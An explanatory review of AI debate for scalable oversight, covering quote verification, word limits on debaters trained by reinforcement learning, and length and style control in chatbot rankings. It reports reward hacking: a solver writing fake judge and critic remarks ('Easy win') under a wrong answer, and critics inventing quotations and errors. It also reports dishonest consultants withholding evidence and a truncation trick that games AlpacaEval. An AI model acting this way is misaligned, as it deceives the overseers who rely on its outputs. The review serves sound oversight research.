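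The opponent pointed this out and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is. That line doesn't mention dinner either, so the judge had to infer from the mother's presence that the conversation probably didn't happen on the hike. The other debater then replied that the timing was irrelevant. Quote verification can't settle a dispute like this, but it gives the judge reliable text to reason from.

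A debater can also mislead by cutting a quotation short. Suppose a story contains this sentence:

> Nobody aboard believed that the captain had sold the maps.

If a debater wrote that, according to the story, "the captain had sold the maps", the program would find those six words and mark them as verified. Removing punctuation creates another problem, because a character's question, "You sold the maps?", would match the statement "You sold the maps." But an honest debater who gets one word wrong, or uses an ellipsis to skip an irrelevant clause, ends up with an unverified quote.

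An opponent can correct a clipped quotation by supplying the missing words, and the instructions told debaters that the judge would give credit for exposing misleading quotes. But the opponent has to notice the problem first, and the correction uses part of their 150 words. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen quotations badly, often overlooking a passage that would have proved that answer or disproved the opponent's claim.

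Human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, where no opponent can supply missing passages, and in 12% of debates. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. These consultants often quoted the story accurately but avoided the lines that would have proved them wrong. Verification can't detect such omissions, so the method depends on an opponent who has read the same text.

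### Tasks with nothing to quote

Khan and colleagues expected debate in other fields to need checkable evidence too, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. In their earlier trials on general-knowledge and reasoning questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had mostly failed to help.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested a similar format more widely, using turns of up to 150 words on nine sets of questions. Three of these came with a text that only the debaters could read. On those three, every AI judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than unaided, but less accurate than when it could read the text itself. The other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, had no hidden text and no quotations to verify. On these, judges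 weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate compared with answering alone.

More persuasive debaters still tended to make judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found. Choosing the best of four drafts made debaters more persuasive but did not clearly improve the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues concluded from the quotations-only result that the high accuracy on the stories probably came more from verifying quotes than from argument. They doubted that people supervising very capable AI would have such a convenient tool.

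They also looked at 12 logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning. A program that checked inferences the way the quote tool checks quotes might have prevented some of these errors.

### Citations that the judge cannot open

Debaters can cite plenty of sources on public controversies, but the sources disagree. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three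 rounds.

The researchers assembled a pool of web sources that both sides could cite, deliberately including misinformation as well as reliable pages. Participants couldn't open the sources, so a citation showed at most that some page agreed with the debater. It might not have shown even that, because GPT-4o had expanded short search-result extracts into the longer passages that debaters used. A string match against one of those passages would not prove that the words were on the original page.

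Debate still improved accuracy, from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. After the discussions, participants with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. The mainstream group did better with debate largely because fewer of them abandoned correct answers. Of those who started with the right answer, about 36% abandoned it after a consultancy, compared with 13% after a debate.

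Some of the advantage may come from how the judges were chosen. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then invited back 51 participants who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well to judge the debates. The debate judges were therefore more careful than average and had already had practice. Their accuracy before the discussions was only about two points higher than in the consultancies, so they didn't know much more about the claims. But they may have been better at weighing the arguments.

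## Word limits on debaters trained by reinforcement learning

In the reading-comprehension debates, the strongest pressure on a debater to persuade came from picking the best of 16 drafts. Reinforcement learning applies much more pressure, because throughout training the model writes many responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. The experiment that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026 is probably the best evidence on how well a word limit works under this pressure.

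### The training game

One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the solver and the critic on competition-style mathematics problems. In both roles, it could reason privately before writing the part that others would see.

The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. Working alone, it solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The solver started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker than the solver it was marking. The judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct.

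With r as the solver's share of the judge's eight votes, and therefore its reward, the critic received

1 − r − λ · max(0, w − L),

where w is the number of words in the critique, L is the limit (50, 100 or 150 words in different runs) and λ sets the cost of each extra word. Apart from this penalty, the two rewards sum to one. The penalty is soft, meaning that a critic that ran over the limit lost some reward but the judge still read the whole critique. One more vote is worth 0.125, so a few extra words could pay for themselves if they won it. The solver's solution had no word limit.

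Besides the solver without a critic, the researchers trained one that received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Developers can't use this method on the tasks that debate is meant for, where nobody has the answers, but it gives a rough ceiling for the other two methods.

### Why the critic needed a limit

In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias. A longer critique also has room for more false objections, so the judge may have responded to the number of objections as well as the length.

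In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed during these trials. A likely reason is that the solver can only learn if some solutions earn more reward than others. When a long critique defeats nearly all of them, a correct solution earns little more than an incorrect one. Kenton and colleagues also note that the critic has the advantage of moving second, so it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the solver has to write something that will survive any attack.

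Because of these trials, Kenton and colleagues warn that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless designers restrict the players. They limit this claim to current models and protocols, and cite a concurrent experiment in which critics learned to fool a weak judge with spurious critiques.

### Accuracy and the judge's reliability

With the limit in place, debate did better than training the solver alone:

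| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). Its effect after the peak probably matters more. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, whereas without one it declined. On a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that holds its accuracy is much safer to use.

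Kenton and colleagues also tracked how well the judge told correct answers from incorrect ones, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepted, TN the number of incorrect answers it rejected, FP the number of incorrect answers it accepted, and FN the number of correct answers it rejected. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1. If three quarters of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts almost all answers, choosing them at random, will be right nearly three quarters of the time, but its MCC will be close to 0. The judge's MCC fell steadily during training without a critic, but remained stable for much longer with one.

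The debate figure pools four runs, one for each word limit and one with a different prompt, so it can't show which limit was best, though the researchers found that the limits gave similar results. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly would take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, so the critic may not be the only reason the judge remained stable.

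### How the lone solver fooled the judge

Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments as if it were the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

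Kenton and colleagues publish one of these solutions. In the problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a secretary's pile, in order, over the course of a day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

The solver assumed that letter 9 would arrive right after lunch and be typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders, one for each set of earlier letters that might still be on the pile. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, that makes k + 2 possibilities, and the total is

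Σ C(7, k)(k + 2) = 704,

summing over k from 0 to 7. The solver followed its wrong answer with remarks from an imaginary critic who "can't find flaws" and an imaginary judge who found the argument "Simple & correct". It then wrote "Easy win" and several unfinished lines about being rewarded. The real judge accepted the answer.

Tricks like this carry over easily to new problems because they don't depend on the problem. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, a solver rewarded for correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems than on those it had trained on. The gap was much smaller for a solver rewarded by the judge. They suggest that the judge's errors may be much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

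Late in the debate runs, the solver no longer showed these hacking behaviours, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. It could write as much as before, so the improvement came from the critic and only indirectly from the word limit, which kept the critic from undermining the debate.

A length limit on the solver might have achieved little. Wang's experiments, which had no critic, limited solutions to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the solvers still learned to fool their judges. In one pairing of solver and judge, the answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and the others averaged 183.

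### What critics did within the limit

Some critiques were good. In one problem, the solver had to minimise the product of two positive quantities that add up to 8. It calculated a lower bound for one of them and assumed that the quantity could equal that bound. The critic explained in about 70 words that it couldn't, because a cubic equation would then have one real root where the problem requires three. The judge checked this at length and ruled for the critic.

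In another critique, the critic attacked a correct solution, claiming that the solver had contradicted itself in the case where the first term of a sequence is zero. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim. Both critiques used the phrase "single, outcome-changing error" from the critic's instructions, so the judge couldn't have told the false objection from the real one by tone.

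More often, according to Kenton and colleagues, the critic either pointed out steps the solver had skipped or complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. The complaints sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. The default instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding earned no reward.

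At 150 words, the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, although the solver's accuracy held steady. The blog post by Kenton and colleagues describes "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge" in the transcripts, with words in capitals and demands that the judge reject a solution for its catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The judge had already been instructed to ignore persuasive language. Under a word limit, emphatic phrases leave less room for argument, but bold type and capitals add no words.

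The researchers can tolerate some of this because they keep only the solver's first answer when the model is deployed. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, because they care about whether the solver learns to give correct answers.

### Weaker judges

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to under 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debaters. The critic responded mainly by bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its claims in bold or capitals.

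The quote checker that Khan and colleagues used for stories would have caught the invented quotations, since software can search the text of the solution. It wouldn't have caught a false claim about misreading unless the critic had quoted the problem too.

This judge was most reliable, and the solver most accurate, when the solver could reply to the critique. Both measures were lower with only a critique and lowest with neither. With a reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and no reply. The replies were full of capital letters and accusations against the critic, so the judge seems to have benefited despite their style. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a reply showed no advantage.

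In another test, the researchers told the critic to mislead this weakened judge. The critic made up arithmetic errors, the judge often believed it, and training didn't correct the behaviour. But the solver still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. This is encouraging for the lawyer analogy, at least in mathematics, where a solver can usually do best by getting the answer right. On tasks without a definite answer, a solver might do better by being persuasive.

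Kenton and colleagues think that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang found that a judge's skill may matter more than its advantage over the solver. A 3-billion-parameter judge, six times the size of its solver, was badly fooled after about 26 training steps. A 7-billion-parameter judge, only about five times the size of its solver, lasted about 90 steps. But nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as their solvers, so this is weak evidence about the case scalable oversight is meant for, where the judge is weaker than the model.

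### Restrictions and rewards that worked less well

Kenton and colleagues also tried a restricted format for a solver with no critic. The solver had to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that a weak judge could check them one at a time. It lost reward for breaking the format. Its accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell faster, so the format evidently didn't stop it from learning to fool the judge. The researchers suspect that following the format took effort away from the mathematics, though they didn't study these transcripts in detail.

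The word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error clearly enough for the judge. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this in their post and worry that the judge may then miss subtle flaws in the solver's work. They would like to find a way to balance the game that lets the critic write more.

Another experiment suggests that honest explanation is hard to learn. The researchers trained only the critic, on solutions from a fixed model, and used the true answers to set its reward. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. So it could recognise errors but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge may have changed its first impression too rarely, or been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. The experiment doesn't show whether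 more words would have helped.

### Whether extra rounds help only by adding text

Debate might help only because the models produce more tokens, and so use more computation, when they write a critique and a reply. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), which imitates training by selecting among many samples.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model then estimated the probability that the solution was right after reading each exchange. Suppose that a solver draws n of its N solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and submits the one the judge likes best. If rank N is the best, the solution with rank k is submitted with probability

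(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the judge's favourite solution has an 18% chance of being submitted, compared with 2% if the choice were random. Critics can use the same method to select the critiques that hurt a solution most. The researchers then calculated how often the submitted solution was correct.

The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language. On the programming questions, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. To control for length, Arcadia Alignment gave a solver without a critic a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and reply combined. Debate still did better on the programming questions and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs. This control matches the amount of text generated, but it doesn't test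 whether the judge favours longer critiques.

Other results suggest that most of the benefit comes early in a debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal measured how well verdicts matched the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Across two judge sizes and two prompts, full debates and debates that stopped after the opening statements scored within 0.014 of each other. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about tests on code and logic, attributes most of the benefit to the critic's first message. If so, limiting the number of rounds might reduce the benefit less than tightly limiting that first message, although the post cautions that replies could still be valuable during training.

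Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference to accuracy in the study by Arcadia Alignment. A follow-up comment found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped much more than looking for the most damaging one. This seems to conflict with the finding of Kenton and colleagues that critics who weren't trained alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. The most likely explanation is that a long training run puts more pressure on the solver than choosing among 10 or 20 solutions to one question, and so gives it far more chances to find a trick that beats the same critic every time.

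Where stronger critiques did help, they usually contained a counterexample. One solution used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. After a critique with no counterexample, the judge was 59% in favour of the solution. That fell to 0% with a critique that applied the formula to a centre point with two neighbours, where it gives 6, and put the true value at 4. The formula is wrong, but the true value is 5: one step to reach the first neighbour and then an average of four more to reach the other. The judge had to answer with a single word and no written reasoning, so it probably responded to the presence of a specific counterexample without checking the arithmetic.

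## Statistical adjustment for length and style in model comparisons

A word limit still lets debaters use capitals for emphasis, and it can cut an honest explanation short. Statistical adjustment leaves the texts unchanged and corrects the scores afterwards. Two public rankings of chatbots, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, adopted the technique in 2024. Neither involves debates, but in both, models could improve their rank by writing longer answers.

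### Chatbot Arena's ratings

On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now just Arena), a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each model has a strength β, and

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, while a lead of 1 gives the stronger model 73%. Logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Analysts then usually convert them to a scale like the one for chess ratings. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies the method to a French chatbot arena, uses

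rating = 1000 + 400β / ln 10,

so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, introduced style control in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* adds four terms to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The z's measure how the two answers differ in length, lists, headers and bold type. If a and b are the two answers' counts of some feature, then

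z = normalize((a − b) / (a + b)).

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a 20-token difference counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Normalizing puts all four features on a common scale. The regression estimates the γ's and β's together, and the new β's are the style-controlled ratings.

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

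| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If z is measured in standard deviations and two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. The formatting coefficients shrink by roughly half to three quarters when the regression also includes length, presumably because longer answers contain more lists and bold type.

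The adjustment changed some ranks a great deal:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A version of ChatGPT stayed first. On a subset of hard requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to tie with it for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

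Controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini further in the rankings than controlling for length did, even though length has a much larger coefficient. A coefficient measures the effect of a typical difference in length or formatting, but a model's rank also depends on how far its own habits are from the norm. Also, when the regression leaves out length, the formatting terms capture some of its effect.

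### Tone, and how Arena treats style now

The 2024 formula did not include tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) added the number of emojis and a tone label. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the label by rating the chatbot's side of each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. They lost narrowly even to very negative answers, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". Controlling for formatting, emojis and tone together lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version of Maverick to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

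Whether a rating should exclude tone is debatable. A model that has solved the user's problem can report success, while one that failed may apologize or refuse. Cheerful answers could therefore be better on average, and adjusting for tone would then remove credit for being helpful. The researchers instructed Gemini to ignore whether the content itself was positive, but they concede that positivity may still be correlated with quality.

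Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies the same method to its own votes. The paper's description of the method includes only length, headers, lists and bold type, so the default adjustment probably never included tone or emojis. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment.

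The adjustment isn't the default everywhere. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added two terms unrelated to style for votes that interrupt a conversation. In these votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, as did models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

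### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is cheaper to run than Arena because an AI model does the judging. The tested model answers 805 fixed instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted this regression to the judge's preferences between a model m and the baseline b on instruction x:

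P(m beats b) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · κ_x].

The first term is the difference in strength. In the second, d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across the instructions. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each additional paragraph adds less than the one before. The third term allows for instructions that are especially hard or easy for the baseline.

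Dubois and colleagues then set d to zero, which removes the second term, and average over the instructions:

adjusted win rate = 100 · average of σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · κ_x].

The length-adjusted win rate estimates how often a model would beat a baseline if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A model still scores 50% against itself, and the two sides' win rates still add up to 100%. Dividing the score by length would generally break both properties. The second would matter for debaters, whose rewards must sum to a constant for the game to stay zero-sum.

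The adjustment raised the scores of models that gave short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places.

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues reported that adjusting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered 38 models, and the improvement was not statistically significant at the conventional level (p = .07). The higher correlation suggests that the adjusted AI judge agreed better with human voters, but Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ratings may still have reflected those voters' own preference for longer answers.

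A more direct test was to tell models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Without the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give detail. With the adjustment, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Results varied for weaker models. The gap between the two instructions fell from 10.9 to 0.2 percentage points for the open model Mixtral, but only from 13.8 to 12.2 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and it rose from 5.4 to 6.2 for GPT-3.5. The adjustment also raised the scores of both GPT models, so their gaps shrank relative to their scores. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since a more detailed answer can be more useful.

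### A worked example with two debaters

Suppose that debaters A and B meet 1,000 times. In 800 debates A writes 180 words and B writes 120, and A wins 65% of them. In the other 200 the lengths are the other way round, and A wins 53%. A's raw win rate is

0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 53% = 62.6%.

Let z be +1 when A writes more and −1 when B does, and let β stand for β_A − β_B. The model works with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0.619 for a win rate of 65% and 0.120 for 53%. So

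β + γ = 0.619 and β − γ = 0.120,

which gives β = 0.370 and γ = 0.249. (The figures are invented so that γ matches Arena's 2024 coefficient for length.) At equal lengths z is 0, and A's adjusted win rate is σ(0.370) = 59.1%. A is still the better debater, but about 3.5 points of its raw win rate came from usually writing more.

### When longer answers are better answers

In this example, A may have written more when it had more evidence. The difference between 65% and 53% would then be partly due to merit, and the adjustment would remove that part along with the bias. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps is both longer and better. Neither LMSYS nor Dubois and colleagues assigned lengths at random, so their regressions can't separate the effect of length from that of merit.

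Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that AI judges prefer longer answers mainly because they contain more information. They split an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, which they measure by entropy. When they tripled the length of GPT-4's answers by repeating the same text, which added no information, the AI judge preferred the repeated versions less than half the time. It did prefer detailed answers to ordinary ones.

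Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length and so needs no correction afterwards. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and compared each tested answer with the reference from its own band. To check the results, they gave GPT-4 three different instructions and asked people to judge the answers as well. The last instruction asked for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical:

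| GPT-4's instruction | People, usual reference | Length-controlled score | People, matched length | AI judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant, logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that length control is unreliable, since it disagrees with people by up to 24 points. This is too harsh, because the length-controlled score estimates what would happen if lengths were equal, so it ought to differ from votes on answers of very different lengths. It is fairer to compare the score with people's votes at matched length, where the errors are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. Even this comparison isn't exact, because AdapAlpaca changes the length of the reference, while Dubois and colleagues imagine changing the length of the tested answer.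 The 9.5-point error in the last row is still large. People preferred those answers even at matched length, but the adjustment removed the whole improvement.

AdapAlpaca also gives some idea of how much of the gain from preference training comes from length. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised the scores of three sizes of the open model Tülu 2 by 4.7 to 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 3.2 to 7.0 points when answers were matched for length. So about two thirds to five sixths of the gain remained, depending on the model's size.

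Hu and colleagues acknowledge that matching has a weakness too, because making a model write to a given length may change the quality of its answer. A shared word limit in a debate is a rough form of matching.

Features other than length can also reflect quality. In September 2025, the data company Scale AI launched a ranking of models based on votes by users of its chat application. *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a regression that controls for length, formatting and the time an answer took to load. Models won 67% of comparisons when their answers were 2,000 tokens longer than the opponent's and 20% when 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for all three features lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

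Users also favoured answers that loaded slowly. Scale AI suspects that this is a bias and that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason at length before answering are slower, and in Scale AI's data the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult requests. Controlling for loading time alone dropped the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, and some of that drop may have come from penalising the model for reasoning that improved its answers.

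### When a model never varies its style

In the worked example, length can be separated from skill because A wrote less in 200 of the debates. If A had written more every time, the data would determine only the sum β + γ = 0.619, and any split between β and γ would fit equally well.

AlpacaEval is vulnerable to this problem because it estimates a separate φ for each model. Suppose a model's answers are always between 900 and 1,100 tokens longer than the baseline's. The standard deviation s is then small, d / s is large, and tanh(d / s) is practically 1 on every instruction. The length term becomes a constant that the regression can't distinguish from the model's strength. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on φ, so the regression attributes ambiguous effects to strength first. A model that always pads its answers would therefore keep most of the score it gains from padding.

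The penalty is meant to stop a different trick. Someone can raise a model's adjusted score by cutting its answers to a few characters, except where they are clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributes the losses to brevity. Doing this to GPT-4's answers raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty and to 12.2% with it. The trick worked even better against a simpler method, which averages a model's win rate when its answers are longer than the baseline's with its win rate when they are shorter. That method needs enough examples of each kind, but someone gaming it can make sure that one group contains only a few answers, all of them good.

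Arena's regression uses the same γ's for every model, so it can estimate the effect of length from other models' comparisons. This helps when a model's length never varies, but it assumes that voters reward length equally in every pairing. LMArena (2025) found the coefficients fairly stable over time on its own site, but they may differ elsewhere. *RSI Arena* collected votes in two stages and estimated length coefficients of 0.169 and 0.394, with wide margins of error. If A always wrote more and won 65% of debates, these coefficients would give adjusted win rates of 61% and 56%.

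Debaters are often copies of the same model, which complicates the adjustment. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They attribute this to voters judging near-copies on the few details in which they differ. If so, a small difference in style might count for more between two copies than between unrelated models, and a style coefficient estimated from Arena votes would correct too little for it.

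### From averages to a reward for each debate

Researchers could use the adjustment in debate experiments almost as it stands. On questions with known answers, they could fit

P(judge picks A) = σ(α + κc + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …),

where c is +1 if A defends the correct answer and −1 if B does. The constant α measures the advantage of speaking first, as it did in the model for the detective-story debates. κ shows how strongly the judge responds to the correct side when style is equal. If the researchers also assigned word limits at random, the length coefficient would no longer reflect debaters' tendency to write more when they have more to say. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials of this kind.

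Training is harder, because the debaters need a reward after every debate and the regression only describes averages. Dubois and colleagues suggest that others look into using their correction in training. One way to do it would be to take the judge's probability p that A is right, subtract the average effect of style in log-odds, and convert back:

p′ = σ[ln(p / (1 − p)) − γ₁z₁ − γ₂z₂ − …].

A receives p′ and B receives 1 − p′. Suppose six of a judge's eight votes go to A, which wrote more, so that z = 1 for length. The log-odds are 1.099, subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.850, and A's reward falls from 0.75 to 0.70. If all eight votes go to A, the log-odds are infinite, so the subtraction leaves A's reward at 1. Designers could avoid this by adding half a vote to each side before calculating the log-odds.

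If the judge gives only one verdict, A's score could be that verdict (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the win rate that style alone would predict. Against an equal opponent, A's extra length predicts a 56% win rate, so A would receive 0.44 for winning and −0.56 for losing. With equal lengths, it would receive 0.5 or −0.5.

The correction is the same whether the extra words were padding that swayed the judge far more than average or the rebuttal that settled the question. The length of a rebuttal also depends on the opponent. A debater facing five false claims needs more words than one facing a single false claim, so the correction would penalize honest debaters when their opponents lie most. It is in effect a soft length penalty, like the one on the critic in the mathematics experiment, but it starts at the opponent's length rather than at a fixed limit.

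Arena's formula also rewards debaters for writing very little. In the worked example, one unit of z is a relative difference of 0.2, such as 180 words against 120. A debater who writes one word against the opponent's 150 has a relative difference of about −0.99, or almost −5 units. Arena's formula would add 1.23 to that debater's log-odds. If the judge gave the one-word argument a 20% chance of being right, the debater would receive a reward of 0.46. With the tanh formula and the same coefficient, the bonus could never exceed 0.249, and the reward would be about 0.24.

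### What a debater would learn instead

Suppose that the judge's log-odds for A are the sum of three parts:

q + γz + δu,

where q reflects the merits of the argument, z is a style feature in the regression, and u is one that nobody measured, such as how confident A sounds. If the estimate of γ is right, the correction leaves q + δu. Padding no longer pays, but sounding confident pays as much as before, so training would favour confidence over padding.

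Debaters can easily find substitutes for some of the style features that a formula counts. Arena's formula counts bold type but not capital letters, which the critics in the mathematics experiment also used for emphasis. A debater can also turn a bulleted list into a paragraph that marks its points with "First", "Second" and "Third". Designers can add terms for such habits, as Arena's researchers did for emojis and tone, but only after someone notices them.

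The coefficients would also go out of date. Coefficients estimated from ordinary chat didn't suit Arena's search leaderboard, and debates probably differ from chat even more. Designers would have to re-estimate γ as the debaters changed. But once both debaters had learned to write arguments of about the same length, there would be little variation in length left to estimate it from.

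## Rewriting both sides' arguments in one neutral style

Unlike statistical adjustment, paraphrasing can remove features that nobody has measured, such as a confident tone, because it rewrites the whole text. Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they rewrote both sides of an AI debate before a judge read it. The closest evidence, from AI judges that scored or compared rewritten answers, is mixed.

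### The procedure

One turn of a debate would go like this:

1. The debater submits an argument.
2. The trusted paraphraser rewrites it under a written style guide.
3. A separate checker compares the two versions and lists anything that the paraphraser added, lost or changed.
4. The debater reads the new version and may object to a distortion. If the checker agrees, the paraphraser tries again.
5. The judge and the opponent receive only the rewritten text.

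The opponent needs to see the same rewritten text as the judge, because otherwise it might use its reply to attack a word the judge never saw. The rewriter has to leave verified quotes unchanged, since a reworded quote no longer matches the source.

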